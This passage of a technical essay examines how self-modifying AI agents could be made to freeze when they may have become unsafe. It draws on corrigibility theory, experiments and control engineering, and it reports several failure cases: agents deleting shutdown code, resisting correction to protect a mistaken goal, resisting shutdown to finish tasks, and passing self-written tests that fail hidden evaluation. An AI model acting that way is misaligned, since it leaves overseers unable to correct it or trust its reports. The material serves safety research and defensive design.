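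These kinds of damage also make the detector look better than it is. Developers measure a detector by planting faults in a healthy agent. Suppose it catches 95% of them, but one in five real harmful changes also disables the detector or the willingness to stop. The agent then fails to freeze after $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 24\%$ of harmful changes, instead of 5%. If 1% of changes are harmful, the chance that a change is harmful when no alarm sounds appears to be 0.05% (ignoring false alarms), but is actually 0.24%, nearly five times higher. The "one in five" is invented, and a real estimate would require tests with planted faults that damage the detector and the stop rule as well as the agent's ordinary work.

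### Why an uncertain agent might stop

One way to protect an agent's willingness to stop is to give it its own reason to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that wants whatever a certain person wants but is unsure what that is. The robot has a plan with value $U$ to the person. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the plan and wait while the person decides. Waiting resembles a freeze because the robot stays on but leaves the decision to someone else.

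A perfect judge allows the plan only if $U$ is positive. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is then

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

which is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that the plan could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose the billing agent has written a new refund procedure and assigns a probability of 0.9 to its being worth +10 and 0.1 to its being worth −50. Using it at once has an expected value of $9 - 5 = 4$. If the agent waits, the judge allows the procedure when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so the expected value is 9. The agent therefore gains 5 by waiting, and it will wait as long as the loss from the delay is less than 5.

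Suppose an update makes the agent 99% confident in the procedure. The agent then values acting at once at $9.9 - 0.5 = 9.4$ and waiting at 9.9, so the gain from waiting falls to 0.5. If the delay reduces the value of waiting by 1, the agent would have waited before the update but acts after it. The new confidence may have no basis. If the chance of harm is still 10%, acting is worth 4, and waiting would have been worth 8 even with the delay. The agent can't discover the mistake from its own calculation, because it calculates with the mistaken probability. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this dependence on the agent's belief explicit by treating the game as one of incomplete information, in which the person knows the value of the plan and the robot has only a subjective belief about it.

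A more confident agent also tolerates less human error. Suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict with probability $e$, whether the procedure is good or bad. Waiting is then worth $9 - 14e$ to the agent that is 90% confident, which beats acting at once if the judge errs less than 36% of the time. The agent that is 99% confident will wait only if the judge errs less than about 5% of the time, even when the delay has no downside, and few human evaluators could promise that accuracy on a hard case.

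An agent is sometimes right not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. A changed billing agent could come to see its evaluators as similarly unfit to switch it off, and nothing in their off-switch game would correct that view.

Designers could try to build in extra doubt, but too much makes a system less useful. An agent that asks about every refund, for example, is safe but of little use. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More doubt strengthened its incentive to wait, but doubt beyond that point made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

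### When the agent has finished learning

In the off-switch game, the agent waits because the person knows something it does not. After watching a million refund decisions, it may predict the person's verdict so well that it learns nothing by waiting, and so gains nothing by deferring. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* discusses the wider approach of assistance games, in which an AI infers people's goals from their actions and works towards them. A "fully updated" agent has learned all it can in this way. If its method of inference was wrong, it is now confident in the wrong goal and has no reason to treat a person's objection as new information.

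Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues raised an early form of this objection in *Corrigibility* (2015). Their example is an agent whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It does not know what satisfies them, and its programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. Instead, it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. The agent is uncertain only about what satisfies people, but the error is in its instructions for finding out.

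A self-modification may make an agent's confidence inaccurate. This weakens one possible defense of the off-switch game, which is that designers should concentrate on keeping that confidence accurate. The defense rests on the claim that an agent with accurate beliefs would be right to act once it had nothing left to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the effects of a wrong model to future work. Even with a perfect judge, an agent that is certain is indifferent between deferring and deciding for itself, so a small penalty for delay would lead it not to wait.

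A freeze rule offers a somewhat better reply. Even if the agent has finished learning what its users want, each update gives it a new reason to ask for outside judgement, because it may no longer act on what it learned. This works only while the agent treats its own updates as a reason for doubt, and an update could change that too. The game also assumes that the person is the only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent with another source might disable its switch, consult that source, and decide for itself. A billing agent would be doing much the same if it ran its own safety test instead of waiting for the evaluators.

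### Building in the willingness to stop

Soares and colleagues look for a willingness to accept correction that does not depend on what the agent still has to learn. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction and shutdown, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems. A self-initiated freeze needs the last two properties most. An agent with both might report a damaged detector and would keep its stop rule through each update.

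The paper studies a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. If shutting down is worth less to the agent than working, the agent has a reason to keep people from pressing the button. If it is worth more, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving badly. A proposed remedy, called utility indifference, balances the two:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f & \text{if somebody presses it} \end{cases}$$

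$U_N$ is the value of normal work, $U_S$ rewards a proper shutdown, and $f$ is a compensation term that makes the expected totals equal. The agent then shuts down when someone presses the button, and it will not give up anything to make a press more or less likely.

But it will not pay anything to keep the button working either. Suppose a rewrite would speed up the agent's work by 0.01 units of value and delete the code that obeys the button. With invented values, the agent's choice looks like this:

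| | Keep the shutdown code | Delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of normal work | 100 | 100.01 |
| Value of the shutdown, if someone presses the button | 50 | −1,000 |
| Compensation $f$ | 50 | 1,100.01 |
| Total if someone presses the button | 100 | 100.01 |

The agent does better by deleting the shutdown code whether or not anyone presses the button, because the compensation grows to cover the damage. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however bad the failed shutdown. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists among the aims of this research that an AI should want to preserve the switch even when it can modify itself, and the simple construction fails to achieve this. The agent need not dislike shutdown to delete the code, since running the code takes time that deletion would save.

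The construction can also make an agent seek shutdown, because the compensation leads it to plan as if nobody will press the button. Suppose the agent receives 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5. If the agent first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. A billing agent that reasoned this way about freezes would arrange to be frozen whenever its weekly results were poor.

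Soares and colleagues object to another obvious remedy, penalising an agent for resisting correction, because it gives the agent a reason to search for forms of resistance that the penalty does not cover. A penalty for every unapproved self-modification, for example, would encourage an agent to find lasting changes that do not count as self-modification. They would prefer a system that has no reason to search for ways to resist.

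A variant of utility indifference by Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the paper, keeps the agent from losing its shutdown code, but it makes the agent act as if it held false beliefs and accept bad gambles. It is also unclear how much effort an agent should put into keeping its stop rule intact. If this takes priority over everything else, the agent may use most of its resources to check repeatedly that it can still stop. The paper leaves the problem unsolved.

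These proofs concern idealised agents that maximise an explicit utility function, and language models are not built that way. But the stop rule can disappear from other systems in the same way, because any process that rewards speed can easily remove a rule that takes a little time every day and matters only once a year.

### When goals survive self-modification

An agent might protect its stop rule if the rule were part of its goal, because an agent that changes its goal usually becomes worse at achieving the original one. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) concludes that an agent which judges proposed changes by its present goal will not choose to alter that goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) strengthens this result and shows how much it depends on how the agent evaluates its future.

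"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" compares three designs, using the example of a chess program that can rewrite its own utility function through a bug. A "hedonistic" agent evaluates each future by the utility function it will have then, so it assigns maximum utility to every position and no longer tries to win. An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function but predicts its future as if self-modification had no effect on its behaviour. It can't distinguish a harmless change from a disastrous one, so it may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts how a changed version would act. It leaves the utility function alone because a program that valued every position equally would play worse chess.

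Each design would fail differently under a freeze rule. The hedonistic billing agent would rewrite the score that measures how well it handles refunds, and so destroy its own detector. The ignorant agent could delete its detector or its stop rule during an ordinary clean-up. The realistic agent would preserve the stop rule through any number of updates if the rule was in its goal from the start, but it would preserve mistakes in the goal just as carefully. If the designers left the rule out or wrote it badly, the agent would resist their attempts to correct it, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge.

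The good result for realistic agents also needs two strong assumptions, that the agent starts with an optimal policy and that it knows exactly what each self-modification will do. Current systems do not have that foresight. An agent that saves a note on how to close disputes faster does not work out how the note will affect its judgement three months later, as the earlier experiments with harmless memories showed. In this respect, it is probably most like the ignorant agent. One task that Everitt and colleagues leave open is replacing the assumption of perfect knowledge with a general ability to learn the effects of changes.

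### Experiments on stopping

No experiment discussed here tests whether a language model freezes because it suspects that it has become unsafe. The closest one examines when models stop rewriting themselves. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to edit their own system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it out in test conversations, and then either adopted the draft or declared that it was finished. The instructions for a run asked the model to improve itself, asked it to make itself happier, or set no goal. Each model did three runs under each instruction, 54 in all, normally with a limit of 20 versions.

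Stroganov tested whether the changes did anything by taking pairs of successive prompts from the improvement runs and having the model answer the same question under each. The same model, under the older prompt, then chose the better answer without being told which prompt had produced which. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed.

| Model | Runs in which it stopped itself | Average number of versions | Drafts rejected | New version better / worse / no reliable difference |
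|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 2.8 | 72% | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 3.0 | 68% | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 12.6 | 18% | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 13.7 | 16% | 3 / 8 / 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 17.7 | 44% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 18.0 | 4% | 0 / 0 / 20 |

The two Claude models stopped after a single new version in 6 of their 18 runs and never went beyond ten. GPT-4o stopped itself only once. To test whether it would eventually stop without the limit, Stroganov extended one of its improvement runs by hand, and it had not stopped by version 101. (The averages count that run as 20.) The prompt had settled at 200 to 300 words, with about 30% of its distinct words new in each version. At version 50, GPT-4o reported significant progress in empathy and ethics, although it had mostly swapped adjectives, such as "Unbounded" for "Enhanced".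 In the blind comparison, it could not reliably tell any of the 20 sampled versions from its predecessor.

This is useful evidence that models differ a lot in their readiness to stop and that developers can measure it. The instructions also mattered. Models stopped in 15 of 18 runs with no set goal, but in only 7 of 18 when the task was to improve. A freeze rule has to work when the task is to improve, because that is why companies let agents modify themselves. However, the models stopped because they saw nothing left to improve. An agent that has become unsafe may still see plenty of possible improvements, and one that stops editing because it is satisfied has not asked anyone to test it.

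The results for GPT-5.1 look more like a failure to detect decline. Its prompts grew from about 800 to 2,400 words in the improvement runs, and the blind comparison favoured the older version more than twice as often as the newer one. The model had tested each version before adopting it but missed the decline. The models decided between versions on the basis of a single conversation each time. Across 631 notes and explanations from the improvement runs, none of them considered that a difference between two versions might be due to chance, or repeated a test to find out.

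One of the Claude runs shows how a stop rule could disappear without ill will. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its own prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." It had concluded that instructions on how to apply values were unnecessary, and its own tests of the shorter prompt showed no loss. The original prompt contained no freeze rule, but such a rule would have been the kind of instruction the model removed, and ordinary test conversations would not have revealed that it was gone.

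The numbers support only tentative conclusions. With three runs per condition, one different outcome moves a rate by 33 percentage points. The models changed only their prompts, not their weights, and newer models may behave differently. The model under study was the only judge of quality. Claude also helped write the manuscript, which Stroganov discloses as a possible source of bias.

The evidence on whether models can report on their own state is mixed. Researchers have found since 2025 that some models can describe a habit they acquired in fine-tuning, such as a taste for risk, even though no training example described it. Self-reports can therefore be informative, but they can also be wrong about much simpler things. In one of Stroganov's test conversations, a version of Claude Opus 4.5 complained that its prompt used the word "sycophancy" several times, when the word did not appear there.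 The model admitted the error when the tester pointed it out. The tester could check that claim against the prompt, but nobody has a comparable text for checking what a model reports about a change in its weights.

### Experiments on quitting

There is better evidence on whether an agent that notices a problem will act on it. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 tasks with simulated tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The requests were harmless but left out important information. Each model worked under three sets of instructions: one that did not mention quitting, one that permitted it at any time, and one that required it in listed situations, such as when the agent could not rule out harm from any available action. Another language model rated each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

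Giving agents permission to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. An explicit requirement raised it by 0.40 and lowered average helpfulness by only 0.03. In one example, a user asked an agent to send all his Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contained two addresses. The agent with permission to quit recognised the ambiguity and sent the money to the first address anyway, whereas under the requirement it stopped and asked. Because an agent can notice a problem and still continue, a freeze rule should specify when it must freeze rather than only permit it to.

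Models varied widely around these averages. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks under the explicit requirement, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 with almost no loss of helpfulness. GPT-4o's safety score rose from 0.89 to 1.87, but its helpfulness fell from 1.16 to 0.85. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its safety score fell slightly. The same prompt instruction can work on one model and have no effect on another, so developers cannot assume that an instruction that worked before a major update will still work after it.

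The safety scores may also overstate the benefits of quitting, since an agent that takes no risky action gets full marks whether or not it had a good reason to stop. In these tasks, the problem was visible in the wording of a request or the contents of a note. Bonagiri and colleagues did not test whether a model would quit because of a change in itself, which is much harder to see. An agent may also be less likely to stop when its own operation is at stake, since in other experiments some models resisted shutdown to finish a task.

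### Keeping the rule out of the agent's reach

Both the theory and the experiments support storing the freeze rule where the system cannot edit it and having at least one trigger that does not rely on what the system reports about itself.

For the billing agent, a separate program could control write access to its prompts, memory, tools and training jobs. The agent could ask this program to lock them but could not unlock them, so it would have to follow the stop rule only long enough to send one message. The lock would stay in place even if the agent later concluded that the alarm was false. Because the stop rule would be kept outside the prompt, cleaning up the prompt would not remove it.

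A second trigger could replay the same refund cases on the current agent and on the last accepted version, and compare the results outside the agent's control. Suppose this trigger catches 70% of harmful changes and the agent's own alarm misses 24%, as in the earlier example. If the two triggers fail independently, about 7% of harmful changes get past both, but there are more false alarms. They will not be fully independent, since an agent that behaves well only on familiar test cases could pass both checks. Yudkowsky's counter of unapproved changes would help here, because if it runs outside the system, changes in the agent's judgement cannot affect the count.

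Operators can also test whether the agent still notices and reports problems while it is in service. Each day, they might add a fake unapproved payment to its records and lock the agent if it does not report the payment within an hour. This would reveal damage to its ability to detect problems even if its ordinary work looked normal. Occasional unannounced orders to freeze would test whether it is still willing to stop, though a capable agent may learn to recognise these tests.

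An agent's own disposition still matters under an external lock, because the lock covers only the places its designers thought of. An agent with broad access to a company's computers could keep its notes in a shared folder or leave instructions for another agent. Soares and colleagues warn against building a system that would resist its creators if it could, because a sufficiently capable one may find a way around limits its creators thought were secure.

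## What stops during a freeze and what keeps running

Whoever designs the freeze has to decide what it covers. A narrow freeze stops only training, and the widest stops the agent from doing anything. A wider freeze leaves a fault fewer ways to grow or do harm, but it also stops more useful work.

### From weight updates to all action

The table lists freezes from narrowest to widest, using the billing agent as the example. Each row adds one restriction to those above it.

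| What stops | Risk it removes | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | Training on its own refund records cannot teach the agent worse habits | New notes, instructions and tools can still change its behaviour |
| Memory writes | New notes cannot shift later decisions | The agent still reads the harmful notes it already has |
| Prompt and tool edits | It cannot rewrite its approval rule or build another payment tool | It can start a second agent that nobody has frozen |
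| Starting new agents | It cannot hand its work to an unfrozen copy | It can still shape the model that will replace it |
| Work on successors | Its faults cannot reach the next model through training data or code | It can still pay wrong refunds with its existing tools |
| Action without approval | A person can block each wrong refund | The person may be tired or misled, and approve it |
| All action | The agent can do no further harm | Customers wait, and earlier damage remains |

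Stopping updates, edits and new agents prevents further change, but it does not undo the change that set off the alarm. An agent that has already become unsafe also needs a limit on its actions, such as required approval for every refund.

Memory is harder to freeze than weights, because agents alter it in ways that don't look like writing, such as summarizing, pruning and re-ranking notes. *SEABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that drift out of alignment as they learn, includes memory summaries among the files that make up an agent's system prompt. If a freeze locked the instructions but let the agent refresh these summaries, part of the prompt could still change. Some agents also merge or prune their notes, and *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that once this removes a safety constraint, later versions have no record of it. The paper also describes agents that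 favour notes linked to successful tasks, regardless of safety. A memory freeze should therefore stop pruning and keep the ranking of notes fixed.

If several agents share a memory or a library of skills, the lock has to cover the shared store. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists research in which drift spread from agent to agent, and in which changes to a skill library rerouted tasks.

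If the freeze banned all memory writes, the agent would not remember on Tuesday that a customer complained on Monday. The company could let it record such facts in fixed database fields, like a date and an amount, but not in free text that it might later follow as an instruction.

New agents are a risk mainly because the freeze does not cover them. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* proves that picking the best answer from several agents cannot beat the ceiling of the best single agent, although it reaches that ceiling sooner. Copies are also not much use as judges of one another. In the paper's coding tests, all 30 agents from one model family failed some of the same tasks, and a majority of the agents failed on 23 of the 55 tasks. A vote among sibling agents on whether the frozen one is safe could therefore repeat its blind spots.

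### Frozen weights and a changing scaffold

Freezing the weights is the easiest option for a developer, who only has to stop training. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* argues that freezing the weights does not freeze the system, and compares the model to a craftsman whose hands stay the same while his workshop improves. The argument depends on which changes an agent can make with its current tools, prompts and ways of dividing up a task.

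Suppose that this set stays fixed. The quality of the agent's work then has some ceiling $B$. If it starts at $V_0$ and gains $\eta_t$ on average in round $t$, the gains can add up to no more than the room available:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \leq B - V_0$$

An agent that starts at 0.4 and can reach 0.6 has only 0.2 to gain, so at most 20 rounds can improve it by 0.01 or more. After that, its revisions change very little.

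The set can also expand. In the paper's example, a coding agent is stuck on a test that fails at random, and it writes a small script to isolate the problem. Every later round can use the script to check patches that the random failures had obscured. The weights haven't changed, but if the script raises the ceiling from 0.6 to 0.8, the agent can start to improve again after its gains had nearly stopped. An evaluator who saw the gains fade might have approved the agent just before they resumed.

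Frozen weights probably still set an upper limit on an agent's capability, since no set of tools makes a weak model arbitrarily capable. But the argument assumes that this limit exists and that rewriting the scaffold can expand what the agent can do, and nobody has measured either. The paper proposes an experiment, not yet run, that would hold the model fixed and add abilities one at a time, from running tests to writing tools and keeping them. If the number of solvable tasks never rose, the hypothesis would be false.

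Their existing data fit the theory but don't confirm it. Over three rounds of revision, the average gain fell from 0.156 to 0.029 for Claude Sonnet and from 0.097 to 0.033 for the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The unsolved tasks also became fewer and harder, which could explain part of the fall. In 401 real development sessions, each commit usually changed less code than the one before, but 9,395 sessions by programmers working before AI tools show the same pattern.

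The case for a freeze rule doesn't depend on everything this theory tries to establish, because an agent can become unsafe without becoming more capable. The evidence that safety can decline is more direct. In the memory experiments by Zhao and colleagues, which left the weights unchanged, safety was still falling in runs of more than 800 steps.

Changes outside the model can cause serious failures. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages. According to xAI's statement, quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the cause was an update to code upstream of the bot, "independent of the underlying language model", that was active for 16 hours. The update was not self-modification, but an agent that can edit the code around its model could cause the same kind of failure while its weights stay frozen.

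When the scaffold is locked, it can be hard to tell whether an agent is using a tool or gaining one. Writing a test is ordinary work for a coding agent, but running the test lets it check patches that it could not check before. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* offers no principled way to distinguish the two. A freeze could distinguish them by how long the change lasts. For example, the agent might write scripts in a temporary workspace that a separate program wipes after each task. This would work less well for a very long task, since the agent could accumulate many scripts before the wipe.

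### Freeze, rollback and shutdown

A freeze leaves the fault in place, but it also preserves the agent in the state that raised the alarm. Investigators can replay the same refund cases and remove the agent's notes one at a time to see which one causes the missing approvals.

Rollback replaces the agent with an earlier version, which removes the fault if that version was sound. It is hard to know how far back to go. In the earlier detection example, the alarm came about 100 updates after a fairly large harmful change and about 2,000 updates after a small one, so going back 500 updates would remove the large change but not the small one. *Your Agent May Misevolve* reports that a specific incident can trigger a decline that comes from memory, whereas declines from changes to the model build up gradually. After a gradual decline, there may be no clean version more recent than the last one outsiders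 accepted, and returning to that version discards every improvement made since.

The rollback also has to cover every part of the system, because nobody has tested the old weights with the new memory. Even after a full rollback, the agent will meet the same customers and may learn the same bad habit again. A rollback does not recover refunds the agent has already paid, and other agents may have copied its notes.

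For the billing agent, the best choice is probably for the company to save a complete copy of the suspect agent, put the last accepted version into service with self-modification locked, and let investigators work on the copy offline. This fails if the work has changed so much that the older version can no longer do it.

Shutdown ends the agent's actions but may leave dangerous work half finished. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish a system that has not yet broken a safety limit from one that can still avoid breaking it. A car at distance $d$ from a wall, with speed $v$ and maximum braking $a$, can stop in time only if

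$$v^2 \leq 2ad$$

A car travelling at 100 miles per hour needs about 125 metres to stop, even when braking hard at 8 metres per second squared. If it is two feet from a wall at that speed, it has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash.

Some systems cannot safely stop at all. A ground vehicle can come to rest, but a fixed-wing aircraft needs a safe circle to fly and a spacecraft needs a safe orbit. A billing agent can stop, but if its alarm sounds while it is moving payments to a new bank, with the old payments cancelled and the new ones not yet made, it should finish or reverse that batch first. Its designers have to choose such stopping points in advance, because the agent's judgement is in doubt once the alarm sounds.

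### Precedents in control engineering

Control engineers have built systems that keep working when their most capable part can no longer be trusted. In the best-known design, the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify does the normal work, a simple verified controller stands by, and a switching rule determines which one is in charge. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this design to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

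*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. A fast but unverified program sorts a list. A verified checker lets it rearrange the items but not alter them, then confirms that they are in order. If the answer is wrong or late, a slow verified program does the sorting, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does. Sha also gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose normal flight software is new and complex. Its secondary software uses control laws from the older 747, and the normal software should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary software can handle.

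*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a recoverable state as one from which the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. The switching rule switches control to the simple controller before the system leaves the set of recoverable states, with a margin for how far the system could move between checks.

The Simplex design is attractive for self-modifying AI because its guarantee does not depend on the advanced controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers need not repeat the safety verification when that controller changes. An AI system inside a perfect version of Simplex could therefore rewrite itself any number of times.

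Adaptive flight control is a closer match for the freeze itself, because the advanced part learns while it works. NASA flew a modified F-15 with a neural network that learned in the air to compensate for failures such as a jammed tail surface. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, give the network's correction to the controls as

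$$U_{ad} = W^T B_a$$

where $W$ stands for the network's weights and $B_a$ for a combination of its current inputs, such as sensor readings. Learning changes $W$. A learning freeze holds $W$ constant, but $B_a$ still varies with the flight, so the network goes on correcting the controls. If $W$ is wrong, the corrections remain wrong.

NASA's safety monitor tracked the network's commands with a moving window and acted in two stages. If the commands pushed in one direction until they reached the edge of the window, the monitor capped them and signalled the network to stop learning. If they stayed at the edge for another 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the monitor disconnected the network and the aircraft flew on under its conventional control laws.

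It was difficult to disconnect the network at the right time. When engineers inserted a severe pitch fault, an earlier monitor with fixed limits disconnected the network at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. The new monitor, which used a moving window, held the aircraft to about 2.3 g. In a few cases, however, it was too sensitive and disconnected the network moments after the network had started.

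The same programme shows a danger of freezing only part of a learning system. An earlier network stopped adapting when its errors were small, so that its weights would not change on a healthy aircraft. Burken, Hanson and colleagues report in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that it had many separate thresholds for this, so after a failure some weights grew while others stood still, and the learning became uncoordinated. This was one of several faults in that version. With a jammed control surface, pilots rated the aircraft 5 on average with adaptation and 4 without it, on a scale where lower is better. An AI agent could have a similar problem if its instructions were frozen while its notes kept changing, until the two contradicted each other.

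These were research flights. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, reported that US regulators had not certified any flight controller that learns in use. He wrote that switching learning off when errors are low was easy to try in simulation but hard to verify by analysis.

### Where the analogy fails

A general-purpose AI system has no fully verified fallback. The billing agent's last accepted version passed its tests, but nobody has proved it safe. A short program that refers every refund to a person is simple enough to verify, but it can't do most of the agent's work. A model that writes software or advises doctors has no equivalent of the 747's control laws.

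Checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. In one case study, neural networks control groups of F-16 aircraft, which provably avoid collisions even though the networks sometimes issue unsafe commands.

But the checks need an exact definition of safety. Engineers can require two aircraft to stay 30 metres apart and calculate whether a command will break that rule, but nobody can write a comparable formula for honest advice or a fair refund. For an AI agent, such checks can enforce narrow limits, such as blocking any payment above 500 dollars. This is worth doing, but it would not catch an agent that misled customers about refunds of 50 dollars.

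The set of recoverable states is also much harder to define for an AI agent than for an aircraft. Physics limits how far an aircraft can move in a tenth of a second, so designers can calculate a safety margin. An agent can send a customer's records to a stranger in one step, and no fallback can undo that.

Sha also requires that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one or the switching rule. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that puts the safety controller and the switch on a separate processor. Similar separation would help with an AI agent, but unlike flight-control software, a capable agent might still persuade an operator to change the switch.

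### Letting corrections through

A lock that rejected every update would also reject the developers' repairs. When Grok began posting extremist messages, xAI paused its replies. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI then removed the faulty code and restructured the system. Under a complete ban on updates, xAI could still have paused Grok's replies but could not have made those repairs.

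A complete ban could also serve a system that wants to keep its present values. It would help protect a mistaken goal in the "realistic" agent that Everitt and colleagues analysed. Such an agent might pass every test of its willingness to freeze because the freeze would shield it from retraining, so willingness to freeze is not enough to show that an agent is corrigible.

The freeze should therefore block changes the system starts itself but allow changes made by authorised people. The program that controls write access could accept only updates signed with a key the developers keep out of the agent's reach. Before each update, it would save the existing version so that a correction does not destroy evidence. Flight engineers have used similar arrangements. Simplex allows upgrades to the advanced controller, and NASA's team could change the F-15 network's gains and limits through configuration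 files without rebuilding the flight program. Anthropic's waiting period for new models likewise exempts safety work.

A signature on a change does not show who wrote it. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* cites Anthropic's report that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase. If a developer asks the frozen agent to write its own repair and signs the result unread, the agent has modified itself. A frozen agent can still help its developers, as Yudkowsky wanted, by explaining what it changed and suggesting causes of the problem, while somebody else writes the repair.

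Authorised changes can also be harmful, as xAI's own update was when it broke Grok. Developers could immediately apply a change that only takes something away from the agent, such as access to a payment tool. A change that retrains the agent or gives it new abilities creates another untested version, which the outside evaluators should test before it goes into service.

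## External re-evaluation and the decision to restart

The billing agent could check itself in a few minutes, whereas outside evaluators may need weeks. Freezes would cause little disruption if the agent's own check were good enough to end them, but recent experiments show that self-written tests can fail badly even when the agent isn't trying to cheat.

### When an agent writes its own tests

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026), seven language models wrote programs that play Atari video games. In each of a run's ten rounds, the model read its current code and test results, then rewrote both the program and the tests used to evaluate it. The researchers also scored each program in a hidden evaluation under slightly different conditions, such as a game that sometimes repeats the player's last move, and never showed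 the models those scores.

All 35 final programs, one for each model and game, scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the models' own tests. In the hidden evaluation, 15 of them did worse than random play. GPT-5.5's programs got full marks on its own tests in all five games, but its Breakout program scored only 7.4 points in the hidden evaluation, compared with 30.5 for a human player and 1.7 for random play. Its Pong program lost by the largest possible margin.

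Some models never found a program that worked, but their tests were easy enough to pass anyway. Others found one and later overwrote it, but the tests changed along with the program and continued to pass. Guo and colleagues attribute this overwriting mainly to weaker models. They argue that stronger models are more stable but test their programs under conditions unlike those of real use. An evaluator could catch overwriting by rerunning an old test, but would need new tests to catch the stronger models' mistake. The published numbers only weakly support this contrast between weaker and stronger models. In a smaller comparison on Breakout, GPT-5.5 lost 56% of its best score by the end of an unprotected run, and MiniMax-M2.7, the weakest player of the four models, lost 64%.

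Two obvious remedies did not work. The first let a model change its tests only to make them stricter, but a model can comply by adding strict tests of situations it already handles. The second required the model's program to beat a trivial opponent, which almost any program can do. Under each rule, four of six models ended with a lower Breakout score than under no rule.

The researchers' own remedy, the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL), leaves the model's tests in place but takes away their power to approve a change. A separate scoring program plays the new version and the current one on hidden games, and accepts the new version if

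$$c \geq b - \max(\delta_{\min},\; \rho\,|b|)$$

where $c$ and $b$ are the average scores of the new and current versions, and the last term is an allowance for small differences. The model learns only whether it passed. If it failed, it goes back to its previous program and tests. With SEAL, all six models finished higher on Breakout. GPT-5.5 rose from 7.4 to 15.2 and Gemini-3-Flash from 7.9 to 30.0. In twelve comparisons on other games, SEAL did better in nine and tied in two.

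The hidden test probably accounts for less of the improvement than these figures suggest, because the conditions did not all allow the same number of attempts. When the researchers equalised the attempts for four models, the average score was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with SEAL. A gate that used the model's own tests, but restored the old version after a failure, reached 13.9. Rollback with self-written tests therefore produced about 80% of SEAL's gain. The results also rest on about three runs per condition, and scores varied widely between runs.

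The hidden test was also sometimes wrong. In one run, it accepted a change that raised the score on its own games from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the final evaluation score from 17.6 to 13.8. Because SEAL compares each new version with the current one, small losses within the allowance can add up, as they can with any baseline that moves at every update.

Guo and colleagues also give a more general argument for outside evidence. Let $P_+$ be the distribution of everything the agent can observe when a change is good, and $P_-$ the same when the change is bad. If a check based only on those observations rejects good changes with probability $\alpha$ and accepts bad ones with probability $\beta$, then

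$$\alpha + \beta \geq 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)$$

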